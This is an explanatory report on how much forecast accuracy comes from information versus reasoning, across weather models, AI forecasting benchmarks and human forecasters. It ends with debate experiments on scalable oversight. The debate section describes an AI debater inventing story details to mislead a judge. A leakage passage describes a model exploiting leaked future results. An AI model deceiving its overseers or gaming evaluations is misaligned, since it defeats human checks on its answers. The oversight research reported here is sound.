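In tournaments, where forecasters can't profit from finding a neglected market, the best bots do about as well as top human forecasters. This suggests that much of the trading profit comes from covering more markets more quickly than people can. The companies could test this by publishing what their systems had read before each bet and asking human forecasters to estimate the same probabilities from that material.

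## Weather forecasts: better predictions from the same observations

Weather centres can run the kind of test that AI trading companies have not run. They record the observations used in each forecast, so they can rerun the forecast with fewer observations or a different model and compare the results with the weather that followed.

A forecast has two stages. First, a forecasting centre combines its measurements into an "analysis", its best estimate of temperature, wind, humidity and pressure on a three-dimensional grid covering the world. A model then calculates how that starting state will change. Missing information mostly causes errors in the analysis, and poor inference mostly causes errors in the model. But the stages overlap, because the centre makes each analysis by using new measurements to correct a short forecast made from the previous analysis. Where measurements are sparse, the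 model's errors remain in the analysis.

### Taking observations away

In a data-denial experiment, also called an observing-system experiment, a weather centre reruns months of past forecasts without one class of measurements. *Global observing system experiments in the ECMWF assimilation system* (Bormann, Lawrence and Farnan, 2019) reports such experiments at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), covering eight months of weather. Of the five classes removed, the two that mattered most were "conventional" observations, which come from weather stations, balloons, aircraft and buoys, and satellite measurements of microwaves given off by the Earth and its atmosphere.

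Infrared instruments on satellites supplied 57% of all observations and microwave instruments 25%, but the microwave data improved the main forecast scores more. The infrared instruments flew on four satellites and mostly couldn't measure through cloud, while microwave humidity sensors flew on eleven and together observed most latitudes at least every two and a half hours.

Such experiments are hard to score because the result depends on what the forecasts are compared with. Without conventional observations, 12-hour forecasts of high-altitude wind in the northern hemisphere were 8% worse when the researchers checked them against balloon measurements, more than 40% worse against ECMWF's routine analyses, and 12% better against the experiment's own analyses. The apparent improvement is an illusion, because an analysis with fewer observations to correct it stays closer to the forecast that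 went into it, which makes that forecast look more accurate. The problem largely disappears for forecasts three or four days ahead.

Withholding one class of data shows only what that class adds to the rest, as with other ablations. Bormann and colleagues cite an earlier ECMWF study in which removing one satellite system harmed forecasts much less than removing all satellite data.

### Same observations, two models

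In *A comparison of observing system experiments* (2026), researchers at ECMWF varied the model as well as the observations. They made analyses for the summer of 2022 and the following winter, first with all observations and then leaving out each of four classes in turn. They gave the same analyses to two models. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) calculates the weather from the laws of physics, while the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) learned from past analyses how the atmosphere changes from one state to the next.

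With all the observations, the AI model's errors were mostly 10% to 25% smaller than the physics model's in the middle and upper parts of the troposphere, the layer of air where most weather happens. The AI's five-day forecast was about as good as the physics model's four-and-a-half-day forecast in the northern hemisphere, its four-day forecast in the southern hemisphere and its three-and-a-half-day forecast in the tropics.

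Removing the most useful class of observations (conventional in the north, microwave in the south) set the AI model back about six hours. In the north, the AI model was still roughly six hours ahead of the physics model, even though it had no data from weather stations, balloons, ships or aircraft and the physics model had all the observations. Since both models normally start from identical analyses, the AI's lead comes from inference. This doesn't mean observations matter less than models, because each test removed only one class of them. With no observations at all, neither model could predict much about next week beyond what is normal for the season.

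Removing observations usually reduced the AI model's accuracy more than the physics model's. For high-altitude winds in the tropics, where the AI model's lead was also largest, the loss was at least twice as great. One reason may be that a better model adds less error of its own, so errors in the starting state matter more. That would be another case of better inference making information more valuable. The other possible reason is that the AI model was trained on analyses made with all the observations, and analyses made without some of them differ from its training data. ECMWF suspects that this mismatch may matter more.

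More accurate data can make an AI model's forecasts worse if the model wasn't trained on data like them. When ECMWF tested an upgrade to the system that makes its analyses, the new analyses were more accurate, but the AI model's forecasts got significantly worse until ECMWF trained the model further on them. A perfect reasoner would have benefited from the upgrade immediately. ECMWF is also developing an AI model that skips the analysis and predicts directly from observations. In tests of a very early version, withholding observations degraded its forecasts up to a hundred times as much as it degraded the physics model's.

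### An extra day's warning of hurricanes

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, *Nature*, August 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that predicts the path, strength and size of tropical cyclones, including hurricanes and typhoons. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that would normally take about a decade.

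Forecasters had thought that predicting a storm's strength required very detailed data about its core. The DeepMind model uses data on a grid with squares 28 km wide, far coarser than specialised hurricane models need. Its developers don't fully understand why it does so well, but presumably it has learned from past storms how the surrounding weather affects the core.

Part of the gain therefore comes from past information. The model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. AI weather models learn largely from "reanalysis", which scientists produce by running a modern analysis system over decades of archived observations. But the main archives are public, and a rival who downloaded them would still have to learn what they imply, so this counts as an inference advantage. Google DeepMind has since published the trained model, so others now have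 that advantage too.

Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports on the model's live forecasts in 2026 for storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, up to 6 September. The model predicted the storms' paths more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, with errors up to 30% smaller at five days. It predicted their strength about as accurately as the Center did, but a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did best.

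The Center's forecasters had been using the DeepMind model since 2025, so they didn't lose for lack of information. Some of the gap was deliberate, because evacuations depend on their forecasts and they give up some accuracy to avoid changing the forecast sharply every six hours. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, the AI had the smallest errors overall, but its predicted path jumped around from one forecast to the next while the official one moved steadily east. The best human forecasters in IARPA's tournament also revised in small steps, but the AI's results for Lowell suggest that accuracy doesn't require this.

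In October, conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. The DeepMind model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that an analysis by the company HurriLab ranked DeepMind's models first, European and American AI models next, and physics-based models a distant third. The physics-based models also predicted that the storm would arrive at least a day later than it did.

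One storm is weak evidence, though it fits the results from the rest of the season. Wallace Hogsett, who founded HurriLab, and James Franklin, who compiled the season's figures, co-authored the *Nature* paper, but other meteorologists can check their scores against the published forecasts.

### How far ahead can anyone see?

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple computer simulation of the weather using a number he had rounded from 0.506127 to 0.506. This small error in the starting state grew until, within two simulated months, the new run had nothing in common with the original.

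Growing errors don't by themselves impose a fixed limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, who found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. At that rate, halving the starting error always adds five days to the forecast, and measurements a thousand times as accurate would add about fifty.

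In 1969 Lorenz argued that the real atmosphere is less forgiving because errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones. In the turbulence theory he drew on, the time an error takes to spread to features twice as large is proportional to their size to the power of two-thirds. Each halving of size therefore multiplies the time by about 0.63. If the last step, up to the largest weather systems, takes five days, the time for an error to climb through all the sizes is

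5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

however tiny it was at the start. Better measurements can bring the forecast closer to that limit but never past it.

Later researchers judged Lorenz's 1969 model too simple to estimate how far ahead weather can be predicted, but more realistic simulations produced similar limits. Vonich and Hakim cite one in which cutting the errors in today's starting conditions by 90% would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Other estimates put the limit at about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days in the tropics.

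Vonich and Hakim challenged these estimates using GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind AI model. They compared its forecasts with what had happened, calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, then adjusted the numbers slightly and tried again. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by an average of 86%. In a smaller set of longer tests, the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. Nobody could have found these starting states without knowing the outcome, but their existence suggested that the limit might be much longer than two weeks.

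The adjustments could also have been compensating for GraphCast's own faults. When the researchers gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, another AI model, the improvement peaked at 21%. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then kept the starting state fixed and adjusted the model instead. That cut GraphCast's error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% from adjusting the starting state and 80% from adjusting both. The size of the improvement therefore can't show whether the original error came from the information or the inference.

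The researchers used a second model, Pangu-Weather, to help separate errors in the starting state from errors in GraphCast. They accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise adjusted GraphCast itself. The new starting states alone improved GraphCast's forecasts by 31%, down from 79% without this check, and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, up from 14%. Much of what had looked like better information about the atmosphere was useful only to GraphCast.

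Vonich and Hakim are now less sure their 30-day result shows that weather can be predicted more than two weeks ahead, because their adjustments may only have fitted the forecasts to known outcomes. GraphCast's grid is also too coarse to represent the small features where, according to Lorenz, the fastest-growing errors begin. These experiments haven't disproved the two-week limit, though it may be wrong.

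### Is geopolitics already near its limit?

Nobody can calculate a similar limit for politics from equations, but Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue against expecting superintelligent AI soon, think people have nearly reached it. In a passage that Scott Alexander quotes on Astral Codex Ten, they argue that few real-world tasks are like chess, where human limitations leave AI plenty of room to do better. In many others, they say, most of the remaining error is irreducible, meaning that no one could have predicted it from anything knowable at the time. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and use simple software.

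Suppose everything knowable about an event justifies a probability of 30%. A perfect reasoner would have an expected Brier score of 0.21, while someone who misjudges the evidence and says 40% would have an expected score of 0.22. If trained forecasters typically make errors of this size, perfect inference would improve their expected scores by only 0.01.

Superforecasters show why it is risky to declare a limit on prediction too early. They made less than half the error of untrained people, mostly without better information, and nobody knew this was possible before the tournaments. This is consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's claim, which is about people who are already trained.

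In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander puts the chance that AI will forecast far better than the best people at about 70%. He is replying to Daniel Reeves, co-author of a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football and 6% on film takings. Reeves thinks the simple models may already have been close to the limit of what can be predicted. Alexander objects that sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep games unpredictable. Even knowing the teams' past results improved the football forecasts only about twice as much as the market then did. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated this objection and found that the markets' advantage remained small in lopsided games, but Alexander isn't convinced.

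He also points out that professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 on the Brier scale, compared with 0.04 for markets in the football study. This shows that world events are easier to predict than football, but not how much of the professionals' remaining error of about 0.12 anyone could remove.

Alexander then uses analogies to guess how much room for improvement is left. AI might improve on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models, as the elite forecasting team Samotsvety did on ordinary superforecasters, or as chess programs did on human champions. He considers events that a market of skilled forecasters puts at 50%, and estimates that the AI would give the ones that happen an average probability of 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the analogy. If the AI were calibrated, its Brier score across all the events would be 0.23, 0.22 or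 0.19, compared with the market's 0.25.

Alexander admits that these are rough guesses, and chess is a doubtful guide because it has no chance or hidden information. But one tip that is right 80% of the time lowers a calibrated forecaster's score from 0.25 to 0.16, a larger gain than even Alexander's most optimistic figure.

AI's success in weather forecasting doesn't settle the argument. Weather models learn from decades of closely spaced records of an atmosphere that always obeys the same physics. Wars and elections are much rarer, and the people involved change their behaviour. The best AI forecasters of such events are now roughly level with the top human ones, so Alexander expects to know within a year or two whether they will stay at that level.

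If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, large further gains in geopolitical forecasting must come from new information. In the 30% example, perfect reasoning about the known evidence gains 0.01, and learning for certain what will happen gains another 0.21. Such certainty is possible for puzzles but not for mysteries. An AI that learned of a secret order to attack could easily beat the best human teams, but the teams could catch up as soon as someone told them about the order.

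## Language-model forecasters: search against reasoning

A language-model forecaster takes a question, such as whether xAI will release its Grok 4 model before the end of 2025, searches the news and returns a probability. Several teams have published scores from experiments that switch off the search or swap the model while leaving the rest unchanged. These experiments come closer to a two-by-two test than the human tournaments did, though most used models that newer ones now outperform.

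### From question to probability

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that a research lab at the hedge fund Bridgewater built around o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025. Ten copies of the model work on each question independently. Each copy uses agentic search, meaning that it writes a query, reads the results, and decides whether to search again and for what. Several earlier systems used a simpler method, in which the model writes a few queries at the start and gets all the results in one batch.

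Search matters because it can give a model information about events after its training data ended. On 27 June 2025, Elon Musk announced that Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July, and the probability of a release that year implied by a prediction market jumped to between 95% and 99%. A model trained in 2024 could not have inferred that Musk would say this, but it could have found the announcement with a single search.

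The ten copies often disagree because one misses an important article or starts from the wrong base rate. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, a single copy had a Brier score of 0.118, and the average of the ten forecasts scored 0.114.

Another copy of the model, the supervisor, then reads the ten lines of reasoning, identifies disagreements and runs more searches to settle them. Its forecast replaces the average only if its stated confidence in the change is high. This improved the score slightly, to 0.1125. A supervisor that couldn't search did worse than the plain average because it overweighted outlying opinions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested the searching supervisor in another system, where it also did worse than averaging, so its benefit may depend on the details of the system.

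The last step corrects for hedging. Language models of that generation tended to say 60% when the evidence justified 85%. Alur and colleagues use a standard correction called Platt scaling, which here raises the odds to the power of √3, or about 1.73:

new odds = (old odds)^1.73

A forecast of 70% has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. The correction raises these odds to 4.34, which is a probability of 81%. It raises a forecast of 95% to 99.4%. Applying the correction to the average forecast of ten copies improved the score from 0.114 to 0.108. If a forecast is on the wrong side of 50%, the correction makes it worse.

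On the same questions, search improved the average forecast's score from 0.123 to 0.114, a gain of 0.009. Averaging and the hedging correction together gained 0.011, and the correction needs no new facts. Superforecasters' advantage also came more from using evidence consistently than from having extra information. But only 76 of the questions used to test search came from prediction markets. Most of the others asked about data series such as share prices, where news seems to help less.

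### Level with the best people?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, asks AI systems two types of question. Dataset questions come from templates, for example whether a share price or an interest rate will be higher on a given date. Market questions come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and are more often about one-off events.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would give it a lead at least this large about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters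 on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of human-like judgement.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, replied in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and had hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are a large part of what made them good. AI systems have answered newer questions since then, and the institute compares them with the superforecasters by statistically adjusting for question difficulty. It agrees that this comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

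The market comparison also includes little human data. Dominus counts 39 superforecasters and only 57 resolved market questions. Good Judgment adds that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are dataset questions. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the outcome, but these objections are sound. They show that parity with working superforecaster teams is unproven, but they don't show that the AI systems are worse.

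Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which both sides answer the same new questions in the same season. It compares the combined forecast of ten leading bots with that of ten professional forecasters, people it selected for their records on the site. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where each probability is the one given to what actually happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

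| Season | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Metaculus put the p-value for that result at 0.00001. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the shortfall was about 0.3% by summer 2026, with a p-value of 0.935. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

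de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, and he had changed his mind.

The contest doesn't show whether bots and professionals reached similar scores in the same way. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots had the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The bots may have read far more and reasoned less well, or the professionals may have pooled facts that no bot found. Both teams could also be close to the limit of what anyone can predict.

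### Copying the market price

Good Judgment's third objection is that an AI can score well on ForecastBench's market questions without much forecasting. Forecasters see the market's price from ten days before their answers are due. The institute had itself reported that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

Dominus worked out what a forecaster would score by simply submitting that price. ForecastBench now reports results on the Brier index:

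Brier index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Perfect foresight scores 100 on this index, and always forecasting 50% scores 50. As of August 2026, copying the market price would have scored 70.9 on market questions. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, since among that many entries a few will look good by luck.

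The two strongest candidates were Cassi's system, 5.7 points above the copying score, and the superforecasters, 4.7 points above it. Each lead would be statistically significant if tested alone, and other people had singled out both candidates before Dominus did the analysis, so it is reasonable to take these leads more seriously than the rest. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right".

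ForecastBench also runs its own basic models twice on the same questions, with and without the price in the prompt. They typically scored 51.5 without it, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. In Brier scores, that is an improvement from about 0.235 to 0.102. Copying the price would have scored 0.085, so the models' adjustments to it made the forecasts less accurate.

The reasoner is the same throughout this comparison, so the whole improvement comes from information. This information is unusual because a market price sums up inferences that other people have already drawn. A company that wants forecasts about its own suppliers, where no market exists, would learn little from the score of a model that was given prices.

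A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that the forecaster copied it. In one anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price, but a good forecaster working independently would often come close to an accurate price. This is especially likely on ForecastBench, where half the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%.

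Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market. The system wrote that it had relied heavily on trackers of market expectations, although a model's stated reasons need not match what drove its forecast. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. It gives the example of September 2025, when they put the chance of a cut at 100% and the market-implied chance was in the low 90s%. The Fed did cut rates, but the superforecasters' Brier score for that decision was better than the market's by less than 0.01, so only a long record could establish the advantage.

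### Search with and without the price

Alur and colleagues used the 76 ForecastBench questions that came from prediction markets to test the model with and without search, and in each case with and without the market price in the prompt. When the price wasn't in the prompt, they blocked the main market sites so that the model couldn't look it up.

| Brier score | No search | Agentic search | Gain from search |
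|---|---|---|---|
| No market price | 0.116 | 0.085 | 0.031 |
| Market price | 0.103 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
| Gain from price | 0.013 | 0.010 | |

Search cut the error by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it, a reduction of 27% in both cases. The absolute gain was about a tenth smaller with the price, but on 76 questions a difference that small could easily be chance. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that having the price strongly reduces the effect of search, because prices already summarise the news.

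Their evidence is that the price closes 42% of the gap between the model without search and the model with it. The figure is correct, since the price alone adds 0.013 and search alone adds 0.031, but it only compares the sizes of two separate gains. If the price replaced much of what search provides, search would add far less once the model had the price. The Shapley split attributes about 0.030 of the total gain of 0.041 to search and about 0.012 to the price.

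The market price alone scored 0.096. Without search, the model, like ForecastBench's basic models, did worse than the price it was given, scoring 0.103. With search, it did better than the price, scoring 0.075. It may have found facts that traders had missed, or interpreted the same facts better. The price may also have been out of date. If Alur and colleagues used the standard ForecastBench price, it was from ten days before the forecasts were due, and the model could search for news up to the due date.

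Their system did less well on busier markets. On 1,610 forecasts about politics, economics and technology, it scored 0.126, while the market price scored 0.111. A blend of one-third AI and two-thirds market scored 0.106, which Alur and colleagues take as a sign that the AI adds information the market lacks. They may be right, but averaging can also improve on two forecasts based on the same facts if their errors are partly independent.

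The table probably understates how much search helps today. OpenAI says o3's knowledge runs to the end of May 2024, and the ForecastBench questions date from July 2024, so without search the model was only about seven weeks out of date. (An appendix to the paper gives an earlier training cutoff, October 2023.) By August 2025, when Alur and colleagues ran the system on live markets, o3 was more than a year out of date. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without.

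Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, much better than the 0.361 of the system without search. Lack of information can't explain a score that bad. The model must have made confident forecasts from outdated information, and the correction for hedging would have pushed its wrong forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. Better reasoning about how outdated its information was could have improved the score to 0.25 without any news articles, but the remaining improvement of 0.15 required news.

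### A better model or more facts?

Search and prices are both information, so this two-by-two says little about inference. Testing inference means changing the model.

Murphy's system, BLF, uses newer models than Bridgewater's did, mainly Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. As it searches, it keeps structured notes on its current probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. In an earlier version of the paper, Murphy reported the effects of removing search or substituting the weaker Gemini 3 Flash.

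| Change to the system | Market questions | Dataset questions |
|---|---|---|
| No search | −8.4 | −0.7 |
| Weaker model | −3.8 | −0.8 |

These are points on the Brier index. For a system that scores 80, losing 8.4 points would double its Brier score from 0.04 to 0.08, and losing 3.8 would raise it to about 0.057. On market questions, search mattered more than the difference between these two models, but neither mattered much on dataset questions. News articles rarely indicate whether a share price will be higher in 30 days, and BLF has separate tools for fetching the history of a data series.

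In the later version of the paper, the difference between the models is smaller. With market prices in the prompt and the results of five runs averaged, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.2 on market questions and Flash scored 83.1. On dataset questions, they scored 62.1 and 61.4. How much a weaker model lowers the score evidently depends on the set-up. Flash is not a very weak model, so neither comparison tests the effect of a large drop in reasoning ability.

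In the WorldReasoner experiments, retrieving documents raised accuracy from 58.7% to 68.8%, and adding causal reasoning without retrieval didn't help. This fits the Grok 4 example, since causal reasoning is of little use when a model has no information about what has happened.

Metaculus has cleaner evidence that inference matters. Its in-house bots fetch a news summary before passing it to a language model with a fixed prompt, so longer reasoning can't change which articles the model gets. In spring 2026 it ran eight models in both a standard version and one that spends longer reasoning, and the longer-reasoning version scored higher in all eight comparisons. If extra reasoning made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, though the pairs weren't fully independent because they all answered the same questions. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the average score against other bots rose from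 4.6 to 11.3.

Metaculus also did the reverse, giving one model, DeepSeek-R1, eleven search set-ups. The differences in their scores were small enough to be due to chance. The bot that did no research was not clearly worse than the one using AskNews, the news service that most of Metaculus's bots use. Alur and colleagues and Murphy, by contrast, found that search had large effects. The results may differ because DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025 and most of these bots don't choose their searches step by step. The margins of error were also several points wide, so a real benefit from search could have gone undetected.

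Alur and colleagues also tested their system with different models, leaving out the supervisor. On the busier markets, its Brier score was 0.149 with GPT-4o, 0.124 with o3 and 0.120 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, though Sonnet 4 had probably seen some news from after the forecast dates in its training. The newer GPT-5 scored 0.141, worse than o3, so a model that is better at most things isn't necessarily a better forecaster. The gap of about 0.024 between GPT-4o and o3 is nearly as large as the gain from search on the 76 market questions, although the two figures come from different questions.

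Better models may also get more out of search. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple Metaculus bot that did one round of research came second out of 96. In spring 2026, the best bot of this kind came eighteenth out of 173, behind more elaborate systems. Metaculus thinks models have become better at using those systems. If so, search and reasoning each make the other more valuable, as they did when stronger models gained more from being shown the right pages of a document. But the drop in rank could also reflect the extra year that rival developers had to improve their software.

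### Why agentic search belongs to both sides

Switching off search removes both the documents and the model's chance to decide which documents to look for. Alur and colleagues separated the two by testing each of two commercial search services both with three queries written in advance and with agentic search, in which the model decides what to look for.

On the 498 ForecastBench questions, the model scored 0.1230 without search and 0.1217 with fixed queries to the worse search service, which is hardly better. Agentic search, in which the model chooses its queries one by one, scored 0.1182 with the same service. With the better service, fixed queries scored 0.1174 and agentic search scored 0.1140. Agentic search therefore improved the score by about 0.0034 with either service, and the better service improved it by about 0.0042 with either method.

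Choosing queries well accounted for more than a third of the 0.009 gain from the best search. The model had the same access to the archive either way, so this part of the gain came from reasoning. Yet a rival given the documents the model found would catch up, though only until the next question. A developer who wants to keep the lead should therefore count agentic search as inference, while someone who wants to eliminate the lead on one important question can treat it as information.

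The overlap also affects what counts as noise. Murphy followed five runs of the same system on one question. All five started at 50%, but different queries turned up different evidence, and the forecasts soon diverged, reaching a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. At least part of that spread came from the difference in evidence, so the spread alone doesn't show that the model reasoned erratically.

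When Murphy added the structured notes to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the typical spread between runs on market questions fell from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0, and the Brier index rose by 5.3 points. The notes made Flash's forecasts more consistent in much the same way. They didn't help OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose forecasts varied slightly more. Murphy can't tell whether the notes helped the Gemini models weigh evidence more consistently or write better queries.

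### When more news makes forecasts worse

The first large study on ForecastBench, in 2024, found that the best AI forecaster didn't search and that adding search made it less accurate. Alur and colleagues blame crude search methods, and their own results with the worse search service and fixed queries support this. They suspect that the typical page that service returned contained little relevant information.

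Double-counting evidence can harm a forecast more than irrelevant information does. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and a rumour appears that is twice as likely to circulate if the event will happen as if it won't. The rumour justifies raising the forecast to about 18%. If five websites repeat it and a model treats them as five independent reports, the model will double the odds five times and forecast 78%.

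In this example, the expected Brier score is less than 0.01 worse for a model that sees no news and stays at 10% than for one that forecasts 18%. It is 0.36 worse for a model that reads five articles and counts the rumour five times.

Vivid news can mislead people too. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung towards expecting the Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, because the Fed had not signalled a stop, and they turned out to be right. An AI that starts from market prices would have shifted its forecast with the market.

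Even relevant articles can worsen a model's performance when it has to keep them all in its context. AI developers call this "context rot". In a test on 100 new questions, Murphy compared the usual system, which keeps its full search history, with one that keeps only its latest notes and search result. The second system scored 2.4 points higher on the Brier index, but the margin of error ran from slightly below zero to 4.4. The result is too uncertain to show that discarding the history helps, but it also gives no sign that keeping it helps.

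Adding more forecasters can make a combined forecast worse for a similar reason. In summer 2026, Metaculus's team of ten bots nearly tied with the professionals, but the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The weaker bots evidently added more error than averaging could cancel.

### Search results from the future

Most ablations are backtests, because waiting for new events is slow. The developers choose a model whose training ended before the events and set the search tool to return nothing published after the forecast date, but search tools often return later material anyway.

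Alur and colleagues asked one service about the share price of the fashion company Tapestry, with a cutoff of 21 July 2024. It returned the price for July 2025, apparently taken from a live display on a financial website. It also used a current Wikipedia page to answer a question about a chess player's future rating, and mentioned a tournament held months after the cutoff.

One study estimated that about 1.65% of its search results leaked later information. Removing every forecast that an automatic checker had flagged barely changed the Brier score, from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Murphy filtered results by date, had a language model check them for leaks, limited the data tools to earlier dates and blocked sites that would reveal the answers. An audit still found later information in 1.5% of the remaining search results.

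Leaks can distort a comparison even when the average leak rate is low. When Alur and colleagues used OpenAI's open-weight model OSS-120b in their system, it scored 0.108 on the busier markets and appeared to beat the market price, which scored 0.111. But 17% of its news queries had leaked later information, affecting 57% of the questions. The model apparently exploited these leaks better than the other models did, which a reader who saw only the scores could have mistaken for better reasoning.

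Leaks can also make search look more useful than it is. Switching off search removes leaked answers along with legitimate news, so an ablation measures the combined effect of both. The live test matters, even with only 64 closed markets, because the news in August 2025 couldn't contain the answers. The system still did far better with search than without it.

### Giving people and AI the same evidence

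In none of these experiments do a person and an AI read the same articles and then each give a probability. Prophet Arena, a benchmark that Alur and colleagues describe, fixes the news sources that the AI models can use, so it is better suited to comparing how well models reason, though the models still differ in what they know from training.

Metaculus could run the human version fairly cheaply, because its in-house bots already turn the news into a written summary before forecasting. It could give professionals only that summary, and give a bot the articles and comments the professionals had collected. Comparing each side's score on its own material with its score on the other's would show how much of its performance came from what it had read. The professionals would need questions they hadn't been following, so that they didn't already know the relevant news.

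The BIN model is easier to apply but less direct, because it needs only forecasts and outcomes. ForecastBench has published more than 400,000 resolved forecasts on market questions, enough to estimate bias, information and noise for many AI systems. The analysis should use only forecasts made without market prices in the prompt, because a system that copied the price would otherwise appear to have all the traders' information.

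## Debate experiments: overseeing an AI that has seen more or reasons better

Forecasts can be scored once the event has happened, but a person supervising an AI usually has to accept or reject its answer before then, even though the AI may know things the supervisor doesn't or reason in ways the supervisor can't follow. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. One proposed solution is debate. Experiments on debate help separate the effects of information and inference, because some withheld information from the supervisor, while in others the supervisor and the AI differed mainly in ability.

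Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, a person or a smaller model, picks the winner. Developers can use the verdicts to train the AIs. The method works only if lies are harder to defend than to refute.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI that has written a large change to some software. A second AI objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing the calculation, the second disputes a step that relies on an outside library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library the company uses. The judge can quickly look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

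### When the judge can't read the story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with judges who lacked information the debaters had. The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words, and each question had a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for three rounds, while the judge saw only the debate. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly.

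For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

After a debate, people who hadn't read the story did almost as well as people who had. The readers' score of 89% comes from the question set's creators, and Khan and colleagues expect that readers would score higher on the questions used in the debates. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between the AI judge's accuracy with no help and its accuracy after reading the story.

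In a further test with an AI judge, the debaters could submit only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Without quotations, the debater defending the wrong answer could invent details about the story, which the judge had never seen. Much of the benefit of debate here therefore came from having two readers with opposing interests search the text and show the judge the passages that mattered. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common cause was that the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

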